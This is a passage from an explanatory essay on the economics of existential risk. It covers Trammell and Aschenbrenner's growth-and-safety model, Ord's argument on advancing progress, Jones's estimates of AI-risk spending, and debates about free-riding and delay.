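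If the hazard never falls, cumulative risk is infinite at any speed of growth, so catastrophe is certain. Faster growth can still make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy if it leads more quickly to a level of technology where the hazard stays high.

For example, suppose a civilization faces an extinction risk of 0.01% a year, which will rise to 0.1% in 500 years and stay there. Its expected lifetime is about 1,440 years. If it grows twice as fast and reaches the dangerous level in 250 years, its expected lifetime falls to about 1,220 years. The probability of surviving forever is zero in both cases, so comparing only that probability would miss the loss of more than 200 years.

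### When progress brings the end closer

Toby Ord reaches a similar worry by a different argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He asks what humanity would gain if everything came a year early, including science, wealth, culture and moral norms. The standard answer is that life tends to improve, so nearly every later year would be a little better than it would have been. Ord replies that humanity will end some day, and that the answer depends on whether the end also comes a year early.

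Suppose that humanity's end has a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out. Advancing progress by h years then means skipping h years at today's quality of life and gaining h years at the final quality. This is worth about (v_τ − v₀) · h, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v_τ is the value of a year at the end. But the date of the end may also depend on progress, for instance if some future invention destroys any civilization soon after its discovery. The end then comes h years earlier, so humanity loses h years at today's quality and gains none at the final quality, a loss of about v₀ · h. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

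Ord derives these formulas in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for a collection on longtermism. He also considers a lasting speed-up, in which humanity does in every 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. If the end came correspondingly sooner, humanity would lose about 1% of the total value of its future, or about 10,000 average years' worth if that future were a million years long. With a one-year advance, it would lose only one year's value, however long its future.

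Ord says his argument leaves open whether progress is better than stasis, and he suggests how speeding it up could still be worthwhile. If humanity's final years were ten times as good as the present ones, a one-year advance would gain the equivalent of nine present years if the date of humanity's end is fixed and lose the equivalent of one otherwise, so it would break even with only a 10% chance that the date is fixed. He complains that advocates of progress rarely ask how humanity will end, although their case depends on the answer.

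The apparent conflict between Ord's pessimistic case and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model comes from their different assumptions. Ord's case assumes that an advance brings the end of civilization forward by the full length of the advance. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, each level of technology carries a certain hazard, and no particular date or invention dooms civilization. A civilization that skips a year of development therefore also skips that year's risk. Ord acknowledges in his chapter that skipping this risk could still make an advance worthwhile, even if all later risk comes sooner.

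A short calculation shows when it does. Let V be the expected value of the whole future, allowing for the chance that it is cut short, and let δ₀ be today's hazard rate. Skipping the coming year loses v₀. It also raises the chance of reaching everything after that year by a fraction of about δ₀, which is worth δ₀ · V. The advance is therefore worthwhile if

V > v₀/δ₀.

At a hazard of 0.1% a year, hurrying makes sense only if the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one. It could easily be worth that much if a safe level of technology is within reach, but it may not be if only worse dangers lie ahead. The civilization in the previous example has a hazard of 0.01%, so its future would have to be worth more than 10,000 such years. It can expect to last only 1,440 years, so it should not hurry unless those years will be much better than the present ones.

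### One path in a fixed order

All of these results assume that changing the pace of progress doesn't change the order of inventions, so the same dangers and defences exist together at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally.

Real changes in pace are unlikely to affect every technology equally. In the example of the civilization with two dangerous stages, the second stage could end when people invent a particular defence. In the slow version, the greater danger appears in year 50 and the defence in year 100, and the chance of survival is 82%. If growth brings the danger forward to year 25 but the defence still takes until year 100, the chance falls to 78%. If the danger still appears in year 50 but the defence is ready by then, the chance rises to 95%, compared with 90% if everything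 happened twice as fast.

The same problem arises if safety improves over time regardless of technological progress, for instance because institutions mature, or if people use a delay to prepare. In Gan's model, safety research done during a delay lowers the hazard of every later AI system. The hazard then no longer depends only on the level of technology, and slower progress can reduce the total risk.

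Ord thinks it may be better to advance some kinds of progress over others, but he warns advocates of growth that they may not like the conclusion. If advancing everything together would be harmful but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse. He suggests that those parts might include much of technological, economic and scientific progress, since these made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, and that it might be better to speed up moral and institutional progress instead.

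## A model in which growth pays for safety

If the hazard depended only on technology, people who wanted a long future could do little more than hope that later inventions would be safer than earlier ones. In the main model of their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the danger could pass because people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. This could happen even if new technology always raises the hazard when policy stays the same.

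The December 2025 version keeps this mechanism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in its abstract that when growth is below the risk-minimizing rate, society does not have to choose between consumption and safety, because faster growth improves both. In the 2024 model of state risk, this range has no upper limit, because every lasting acceleration lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

### What the planner can do

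In the model, a single planner sets policy for all of civilization. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g. The planner lets people consume a share x of their potential consumption, so consumption is C = A·x, and gives up the rest for safety. This sacrifice includes both spending on things like pandemic detection and the income lost when a government bans a profitable but risky process. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because that figure leaves out bans and measures aimed partly at smaller disasters.

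The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and consuming only half of what is possible cuts the hazard to a quarter.

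The model assumes that α is greater than 0, meaning that, as pessimists argue, technology has made the world more dangerous and would keep doing so if policy never changed. It also assumes that β is greater than 1, so safety efforts have diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19% of the hazard. If people already consume half of what they could, giving up another tenth of possible consumption removes 9% of the original hazard.

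The most important assumption is that β is greater than α. Since x = C/A, the hazard can also be written as

δ = δ̄ · C^β / A^(β−α).

If β is greater than α, technology now appears only in the denominator. A society that keeps its consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety therefore becomes safer every year. In the simulation, doubling technology at constant consumption halves the hazard. People could instead consume 41% more after the doubling and face the same hazard as before.

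If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even if society spent every gain on safety. This might happen if, for instance, each generation of biotechnology increased the ease of attacks faster than the budget for defence. The planner could then keep the hazard down only by making people ever poorer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as the destruction of civilization by other means, so in this case the pace of growth cannot affect the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That is a reason to set the case aside, but not evidence that β is greater than α.

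### What the planner wants

The planner maximizes expected welfare but gives less weight to later years. At a discount rate, ρ, of 2% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 14% as much as one today, and a year five centuries from now counts for less than 0.005%. The planner therefore gives almost no weight to the distant future, and if civilization survives for thousands of years, it is because measures that protect the next few generations also protect later ones.

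Welfare per year depends on consumption:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log C if γ = 1.

Consumption, C, is in units that make a life at C = 1 no better than death. The curvature γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, yearly welfare is 0.59 at C = 2, 1 at C = 4, 1.5 at C = 16 and 1.75 at C = 64. It never reaches 2, however rich people become. A very rich person would therefore gain little by consuming more but lose a great deal by dying.

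### When safety becomes worth its price

Suppose the planner considers giving up 1% of consumption. The cost in welfare is 1% of C^(1−γ). In return the hazard falls by about β%, which is worth β% of δ·v, where v is the expected discounted value of civilization's whole future. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

β · δ · v > C^(1−γ).

While technology is primitive, people are poor and the hazard is low, so the planner gives up nothing. The hazard then rises at the rate αg, or 2% a year in the simulation. With γ above 1, growth gradually raises the left side, because there is more danger to remove and a better future to protect, and lowers the right side, because extra consumption matters less. Once the two sides are equal, the planner starts to make sacrifices, and from then on chooses x to keep them equal.

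In the simulation, people today consume about nine times the break-even amount. Giving up 1% of that would lower welfare by 0.0033 units a year, while the resulting reduction in risk would be worth only 0.0015, so the planner waits. Growth changes this by making life more valuable relative to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the starting level of technology so that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, slightly below an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019. When consumption doubles, the ratio rises to about six and a half.

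In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner applies his earlier model to the real world. He argues that people growing out of poverty have overwhelmingly pursued consumption, but are slowly investing more in safety as they become richer.

The mathematics closely follows Stokey's 1998 model of pollution, in which damage rises exponentially as an economy grows, then falls sharply once reducing it becomes worthwhile. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's existential risk Kuznets curve has the same shape. A country that cleans up late can still enjoy clean air, but a civilization that destroys itself before the risk falls gets nothing from the decline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add the conditions under which the hazard falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

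In both models, unrealistically, nobody spends anything on safety until the hazard peaks. Real governments already spend money on safety, even if the hazard is still rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this mismatch to their assumption that the first bit of safety spending is only moderately effective. If it were extremely effective, the planner would always spend something, and safety spending and the hazard could rise together for a while. Changing this assumption would affect the years around the peak but not the long run.

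### Why survival requires γ above 1

Once the planner is making sacrifices, the two sides of the condition above are equal, so

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β · v).

Consumption keeps growing, so the fate of civilization depends on how the value of a little more consumption, C^(1−γ), changes relative to the value of the future, v.

If γ is greater than 1, yearly welfare has an upper limit, and so does the value of the future. C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, so the hazard falls exponentially. The total hazard over all future time is therefore finite, which gives civilization a positive chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

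At γ = 1, C^(1−γ) always equals 1. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so the value of the future grows only linearly when consumption grows exponentially. The planner makes the world safer every year, but the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With the simulation's other values, the hazard ends up close to 1/t itself, and each doubling of the elapsed time roughly halves the chance that civilization still exists.

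If γ is less than 1, welfare grows without limit. The value of the future then grows at the same rate as the value of the consumption that the planner would have to give up to protect it, so the hazard settles at a constant level. At γ = 0.5, again with the simulation's other values, that level is 0.5% a year. Under the planner's optimal policy, civilization would therefore last about 200 years on average from that point.

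Survival therefore requires γ to be above 1, and technology must also not grow too slowly. But a γ only slightly above 1 offers little comfort. In the long run the hazard falls at a yearly rate of

g · (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

At 2% growth, with α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard halves every 104 years if γ is 2, every 173 years if it is 1.5, and about every 730 years if it is 1.1. In the last case civilization can survive in principle, but it must first get through a very long period of danger. Halving the growth rate would double each of these times.

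### How good the evidence on γ is

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They say they focus on values above 1 partly because these produce the important results and partly to match evidence from Hall (1988), Lucas (1994), Chetty (2006) and others. But estimates differ by method, and some are close to 1, where small differences matter most.

The value people place on their own lives provides a rough check on γ. In this welfare function, if γ is less than 1, a year of life can never be worth more than 1/(1−γ) times a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, as in the American estimate, γ must be greater than 0.8. That rules out the worst cases, but γ could still be between 0.8 and 1, where catastrophe is certain.

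Economists infer γ from how people behave at current incomes, but the result depends on how much extra consumption will matter to people who are tens or hundreds of times richer. Better estimates could not easily solve this problem. If new goods keep making extra wealth worthwhile, for example by greatly extending life or creating new kinds of experience, welfare may have no upper limit. A γ of 1.5 today would then be weak evidence about the planner's choices in 500 years.

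### What the simulation shows

The simulation uses a discount rate of 2%, γ = 1.5 and technological growth of 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever, counted from today, is about 65%.

Solving the equations with these values gives the following path.

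| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0% | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | 0% | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 0.16% | 27% | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 0.12% | 61% | 2.9 times |
| 200 | 0.08% | 89% | 6.3 times |
| 300 | 0.05% | 97% | 14 times |
| 500 | 0.02% | 99.7% | 66 times |

More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. The hazard takes about 130 years to fall back to today's level. Over the next century alone, the chance of catastrophe is about 14%.

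To reduce risk, this society gives up 61% of its potential consumption a century from now and 97% after three centuries. People still get richer throughout, because technology advances faster than the sacrifices grow, but consumption eventually rises by only about 0.8% a year instead of 2%. Growth gives the society in this model the means and motive to become safer, but it still needs policy to do so. If the planner never acted, the chance of surviving the next two centuries would be about 6%, compared with 78% on the optimal path.

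Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. One of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings severe regulation sooner. 2PM's summary of the mechanism, "growth builds its own seatbelts", makes safety sound more automatic than it is in the model.

The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ to produce a present hazard of about 0.1% and a peak near year 100, so the model is not evidence that the danger will peak in 25 years. Other values would change the results considerably. If β were 1.5 instead of 2, for example, the hazard would eventually halve every 277 years instead of every 173, leaving much more time for a catastrophe to occur.

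### What faster growth adds

Under this policy, an acceleration lowers cumulative risk by shortening the time spent at each level of technology, as it does when the hazard depends only on technology. Greater wealth can reduce risk further, even when the extra technology is temporary. A brief 10% boost to technology raises the hazard by 10% before the peak, because the planner does not respond, but lowers it by about 2% after the peak, because a richer planner gives up enough to more than offset the added danger.

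The total benefit is nevertheless small. The ten-year leap would make society 22% richer at every later date, but it would remove only about one-fortieth of the remaining cumulative risk, adding about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. Lowering the hazard by 2% or 3% at every future date would, on its own, raise the chance of survival by as much.

To achieve the same reduction over the next 25 years through safety spending, people in the model would have to give up almost a fifth of their consumption throughout that period, whereas the leap makes them richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case is strongest here, because growth that people want anyway also brings some safety. But a ten-year standstill at today's technology would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. The model therefore gives strong reasons to fear permanent stagnation, but much weaker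 ones to fear a single delay.

### Why expected growth matters before it arrives

Expecting faster growth can also improve safety before the growth happens. How much people lose by giving up 1% of their consumption depends on how rich they are now, but how much they gain depends on v, the value of the future they are protecting. If they learn that growth will be faster from next year, v rises immediately, before anyone is richer. More sacrifices for safety then become worthwhile, and the hazard falls. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner present this as a second way good policy strengthens the case for acceleration, in addition to the tendency of richer societies to choose more safety.

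This effect seems minor in the simulation. For a society just reaching the threshold, doubling expected growth from 2% to 4% would raise v by about 5% and lower the hazard by about 4%. The effect cannot get much larger, because γ above 1 limits how good the future can be. At the threshold v is about 73, and even unlimited wealth could only raise it to 100. Today, 25 years before the threshold, the planner would not change its choice on learning that growth will be faster, but it would start making sacrifices at a slightly lower level of technology.

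### Growth compared with patience

Philosophers who worry about humanity's long-run survival usually argue that people should care more about the future, which in this model means a lower discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth can have a similar effect. Raising technology by a given proportion increases what the planner gives up for safety by roughly as much as lowering the discount rate by the same proportion.

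Technology and patience are much less alike in their effect on the hazard, because patience makes the planner more cautious without adding the danger that comes with new technology. With the simulation's values, once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, doubling technology lowers the hazard by 13%. Halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43% in the long run. Technology would have to double four times to match that, which takes about 140 years at 2% growth.

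Population could also affect safety through the discount rate, independently of research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their equations can describe a growing population if the planner cares about the total welfare of everyone alive. Later years then contain more people, which offsets part of the planner's impatience. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. A decline of 0.7% a year would raise a discount rate of 2% to an effective 2.7% and increase the long-run hazard by about 27%, even if technology advanced as fast as before. A planner who cared only about average welfare would not adjust the discount rate for population.

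## Whether richer societies do buy enough safety

In the model, a single planner gives up more and more for safety as wealth grows. The real world has no such planner, so growth will have the same effect there only if people want to spend a rising share of their income on survival and governments turn that wish into protection against the dangers that could end civilization.

### What people pay to stay alive

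Economists infer the value of survival from small risks. If workers demand an extra $10,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a thousand workers receive $10 million for one expected death, so economists put the value of a life at $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies use roughly this figure when they design safety rules. Ten million dollars equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

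Richer people value their lives more highly, but the argument for growth requires that value to rise faster than income. If it only kept pace, people who were twice as rich would pay twice as much for safety, which is the same share of their income as before. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling consumption from today's level more than triples the value of a year of life.

The evidence is mixed. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied American wages between 1940 and 1980 and found that a 1% rise in income came with a 1.5% to 1.7% rise in the value of life, which is close to what the simulation assumes. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman compared many published estimates in 2017 and found a rise of only 0.5% to 0.7% in the United States and about 1% elsewhere. Costa and Kahn's result may be more relevant because they followed one society as it grew richer, but it covers only four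 decades in one country.

Health spending fits their result. Americans spent about 5% of national income on health in 1960 and now spend more than 17%. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that a society should spend a larger share of its income on health as it gets richer, because a third car adds little to people's wellbeing, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have. Higher prices, an ageing population and generous insurance also explain part of the increase. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes more generally that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data.

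Medical care mostly protects the person who receives it, though, and people usually buy it once they are ill. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much this timing matters. According to Jones, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow had earlier assumed a slightly deadlier virus, and their calculation suggested that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28% of GDP.

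People were clearly willing to pay for safety once COVID-19 arrived, but they had not paid for it in advance. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, makes this point in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity. They still had time to respond after the virus arrived, but an extinction-level pandemic might not allow that.

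### Pollution as a precedent

Pollution is the best-documented case of a danger that first grew and then shrank as countries became richer. In a 1995 study of air and water quality across many countries, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that most pollutants increased as poor countries developed and then began to fall, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 prices. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, while the economy has more than quadrupled.

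Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Some rich countries have cut theirs, and emissions within Britain's borders have roughly halved since 1990. Carbon emissions may therefore start to fall as countries grow richer too, but at much higher incomes than sulphur emissions did. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the atmosphere, so cutting emissions later does not quickly undo the earlier damage.

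Much of the difference comes from who benefits. Much of the harm from dirty air falls on people near the source, who can put pressure on the government that regulates it. Power companies could also remove sulphur at a moderate price. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to later generations.

Existential risk resembles carbon more than sulphur in this respect. A country also cannot reduce it by importing goods from factories abroad, which is one of the easier ways to cut pollution at home. There is some hope, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, a danger to the whole world. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were fairly cheap. Advanced AI and biotechnology are likely to be far more profitable, and a government that restricts them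 cannot simply switch to a harmless substitute.

### Can spending keep up with technology?

Even a government that wanted to pay for safety might not be able to buy enough. Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's early model for tying existential risk to the amount people produce and consume, when the worst dangers seem to come from technology itself. The model suits some risks. Knowledge of synthetic biology, for example, may do little harm until many laboratories use it to make exotic organisms. But running one copy of a sufficiently dangerous AI may be almost as dangerous as running a hundred.

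Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that their current model withstands this criticism. In that model, advances in technology directly raise the hazard if society keeps giving up the same share of its potential consumption for safety. Growth can still make civilization safer, as long as richer societies give up a larger share and safety measures are effective enough. The new equation meets the objection to the old one, but it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can push the hazard as close to zero as the planner likes, however advanced technology becomes.

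Jones makes a more cautious assumption about AI. In his main example, half of the risk remains no matter how much society spends. The example covers a single decade, and later inventions might remove the rest. But if even a small part of the hazard remained forever, whatever policy did, cumulative risk would be infinite. If 1% of today's illustrative hazard of 0.1% a year could never be removed, civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years.

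*High risk, low reward* shows why one large improvement in safety would not be enough either. If civilization faces a 20% existential risk every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Permanently cutting that risk by 90% would raise the expectation to only 49 centuries. Rich societies would have to keep reducing the risk for as long as they existed, even long after it had stopped feeling urgent.

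### Rich rivals can still be afraid

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects to the use of a single planner. He argues that treating safety policy as one collective choice between consumption and danger assumes away almost all of the problem. If humanity made decisions this way, he says, it would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, since a single planner has nobody to fight, and it would have prepared properly for a coronavirus after SARS.

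On this view, countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Rivals who trusted each other could have high consumption and very low risk at today's level of wealth, but without trust, growth gives each of them more money for weapons. In the model, part of every gain in technology would then go into making the world more dangerous. The hazard might rise even if consumption stayed the same, in which case the model gives no reason to expect growth to lead to safety.

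One reply is that short-sightedness may be a bigger obstacle than rivalry. If Americans cared about foreigners as much as they care about themselves, they might be willing to pay around ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If they cared that much about Americans of the distant future, the increase could be many times larger. Ordinary carelessness in the pursuit of profit might also cause more danger than arms races.

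Shulman thinks that patience would not settle conflicts between countries and could make them worse, because people who care about the distant future have more reason to fight over who controls it. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared that totalitarianism would last. He also doubts that patience is necessary, because the threat to people now alive would justify extensive safety measures if governments could reach an agreement.

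Shulman seems right about the threat to people now alive, and Jones's figures below support him. Greater wealth might still weaken some rivalries. In Currie's draft model (*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, 2026), competitors eventually stop racing if the race itself makes them rich enough, though the outcome is often still worse than a planner would choose. But getting richer may not stop a country that is racing to avoid conquest.

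### Who pays for everyone's survival

Countries could spend too little on safety even if none of them threatened another. Leigh describes the survival of the species as a global public good. A country that improves its disease surveillance or makes its laboratories safer protects everyone, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages.

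A variation on the simulation gives a rough idea of how much free-riding matters. It replaces the planner with ten equally large and equally rich countries, each of which cares only about its own people, and makes the hazard depend on their average effort. A country that gives up 1% of its consumption bears the whole loss but lowers the hazard by only a tenth as much as if all ten did so. It therefore spends nothing on safety until a worldwide sacrifice would be worth ten times its cost. With the simulation's other values unchanged, safety spending begins about 105 years from now instead of 25, when the hazard has reached about 0.9% a year. Civilization's chance of surviving for ever is about 10%, compared with 65% under the planner.

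Growth still helps in this example. All ten countries spend more on safety as they get richer, so the hazard eventually falls at about the same yearly rate as under the planner. If technology advanced twice as fast from today onward, the chance of survival would rise from about 10% to roughly a third. Under the planner, the same change would produce a smaller gain, from 65% to about 81%. Inadequate policy can therefore strengthen the case for growth, provided that greater wealth improves the policy.

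Leigh gives reasons to doubt that richer societies will buy enough safety. He divides technology into dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets reward the first more than the second. A company that builds a more powerful AI model can sell it, but if it develops a safeguard, many of the benefits go to competitors and later generations. Growth may therefore increase dangerous capability faster than defensive capacity. In the model, the mix of inventions at each level of technology is fixed, so this problem cannot arise.

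Becoming richer also does not by itself remove the political obstacles to preventing catastrophes. Governments can take credit for responding to a crisis, but they have nothing visible to show for money spent preventing one. Voters gain almost nothing by studying dangers they can barely influence. Officials may also underestimate the risk because they lack the kind of long record they have for house fires.

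Leigh nevertheless gives examples in which growth did fund protection. Early cities and factories raised death rates, but richer societies later built better sanitation, hospitals and workplaces. Astronomers have also become better at detecting dangerous asteroids. However, sanitation helps voters within a few years, and no company profits from raising the risk of an asteroid impact. The record is much less encouraging where prevention would mean restraining a profitable technology.

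### How far spending falls short

Economists can test whether governments spend enough on safety without assuming any concern for future generations. Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Spending up to that amount would be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk.

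Jones then models safety spending that only partly works. In his main example, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% over the next decade. Society can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When he varies the uncertain assumptions at random, the best level averages just over 8%. Leigh's lecture mistakenly gives this average as the result of the main example. Jones also finds cases where the best level is zero, because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

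These percentages look too high given the model's assumptions. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 160% of one year's GDP, far more than the protection is worth. The March 2025 draft appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

The simpler calculation does not have this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for 20 years would cost an average American about $17,000. At $10 million per life, this would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by 0.17 percentage points, which would mean removing about a sixth of a 1% risk. Nobody knows whether it would, so the case for spending 1% of GDP is plausible but unproven.

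The case for spending more than today is much stronger. Ord's estimate of $100 million a year dates from 2020, and governments and AI companies have since expanded their safety work. An international network of AI safety institutes now has ten members, including the European Union. But even if total spending had grown a hundredfold, to $10 billion, it would be only about 0.01% of world output. Paying that share of GDP for 20 years would cost each American about $170. That would be worthwhile if it reduced a 1% risk by just one six-hundredth of its size.

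Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit methods that governments already use. According to Jones's summary, these methods can justify large spending on existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work as evidence that actual policy is far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate. They also use its cost estimates to support their assumption that the first safety measures achieve the most per dollar.

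Bans and other indirect costs may make the real sacrifice far larger than $10 billion. Even so, governments do not seem to have made all the inexpensive safety improvements they could. In the model, the planner makes no sacrifice at today's level of wealth because no safety measure would be worth its cost. If real governments are neglecting measures that are already worth their cost, lack of wealth cannot be the main reason for their inaction.

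### Late protection and no protection

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slower growth could lower cumulative risk if policy fails severely enough and for long enough. How long the failure lasts depends on what ends it. If countries act late because they are not yet rich enough, as the ten countries in the earlier example do, faster growth makes them act sooner. If they act late because a treaty takes decades to negotiate or officials take decades to recognise the danger, faster growth only makes technology more dangerous by the time they act.

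The simulation can show how long such a delay must last before growth does harm. In the table, governments do nothing for a fixed number of years, however rich they become, and then follow the planner's best policy. Growth is 2% throughout in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it is 1% until governments act and 2% afterward.

| Years before governments act | Chance of long-run survival with 2% growth | Chance of long-run survival with 1% growth until they act |
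|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | 63% |
| 70 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 53% | 58% |
| 150 | 28% | 50% |

For delays of up to about 70 years, faster growth is slightly better or makes no difference. For longer delays, slower growth is safer, and its advantage increases quickly because the hazard rises exponentially while nobody controls it. The threshold depends on the values used in the simulation, and would come sooner if technology raised the hazard more steeply. The table also assumes that governments act at full strength as soon as they start, but they might need many more years to build competent institutions.

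A slowdown can also be permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as safety improves, at a rate that growth does not affect. Civilization may survive forever if technology advances slowly enough for the safety improvements to more than offset it, but if technology advances too fast, the cumulative risk becomes infinite despite those improvements.

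If governments never respond, catastrophe is certain in the simulation at any growth rate, including zero, and faster growth only brings it sooner. Civilization has an even chance of lasting another 130 years with 2% growth, about 200 years with 1% growth, and about 640 years with permanent stagnation.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that wealth may not reduce risk if countries fail to coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. In the second case, people might be rich enough to pay for safety but respond too late to change the system that threatens them.

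History partly supports both explanations of delay. Rich countries generally cleaned their air before poor ones did, which suggests that wealth helped. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a direct line between their leaders and a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Fear and recent experience explain that timing better than a gradual rise in income. People also had to learn that they could destroy themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan's argument that the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe essentially did not exist 300 years ago. If he is right, no amount of wealth would have led anyone at that time to pay for protection against one.

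## When the danger lies in inventing new things

The case for faster growth has so far rested on lasting dangers, such as weapons that remain a threat for as long as they exist. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The danger comes from each draw, and a ball that turns out to be white poses no further danger.

A reader who objected to Aschenbrenner's early draft on an online forum had this kind of danger in mind. The draft implied that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard rate would stay the same. The reader expected it to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The draft also implied that a sudden leap to the end point of all growth would be almost perfectly safe, while the reader thought it would be very risky.

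If every invention carries the same small risk of catastrophe, the speed of invention doesn't affect the chance of surviving a given number of them. At a risk of 0.1% each, a civilization has a 90% chance of surviving a hundred inventions, whether it makes them in ten years or a thousand. Spreading them out lowers the yearly risk but prolongs it in the same proportion. The chance of surviving a thousand inventions is 37%, and if invention continues forever at the same risk, catastrophe is certain at any pace. To survive forever, a civilization would have to stop inventing or make its later inventions much safer.

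### Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) worked out when a society should stop doing research. In his "Russian roulette" model, each generation inherits the knowledge of the last and decides whether to do research. Research succeeds with probability 1 − π, raising consumption by a proportion ḡ, and kills the whole generation with a small probability π. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption it inherited and runs no risk.

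Let L be the value of a period of life divided by the consumption in that period. Research is then worthwhile, to a close approximation, if

ḡ > π/(1 − π) · L.

If the curvature of utility, γ, is below 1, L settles at a constant value. Research that is worth the risk for one generation is then worth it for every generation, so society continues until an invention causes a catastrophe. If γ is 1 or more, L rises without limit as people get richer, and at some level of wealth society permanently stops doing research.

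Suppose that each round of research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level. With γ at 1.5, society should stop after about 100 rounds, when it is seven times as rich and has run a total risk of about 10%. With γ at 1, it should continue for about 700 rounds, until it is roughly a million times as rich, and accept a 50% chance of catastrophe. Neither result depends on how long a round takes.

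Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in Jones's model, civilization can survive even when γ is exactly 1, because a society that stops inventing removes all the remaining danger at once. In their own model of state risk, it can survive only if γ is above 1.

Jones mentions another limitation of the roulette model, that research can never make anyone safer. He therefore builds a fuller model in which scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, such as better surgery or anti-lock brakes. As people get richer, more scientists work on saving lives. Consumption growth might slow from 4% to 1% a year, for example, but it never stops. This model concerns individuals' ordinary risk of dying, which they can pay to reduce. Jones leaves aside the problems raised by inventions that threaten everyone.

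### How much risk a richer life is worth

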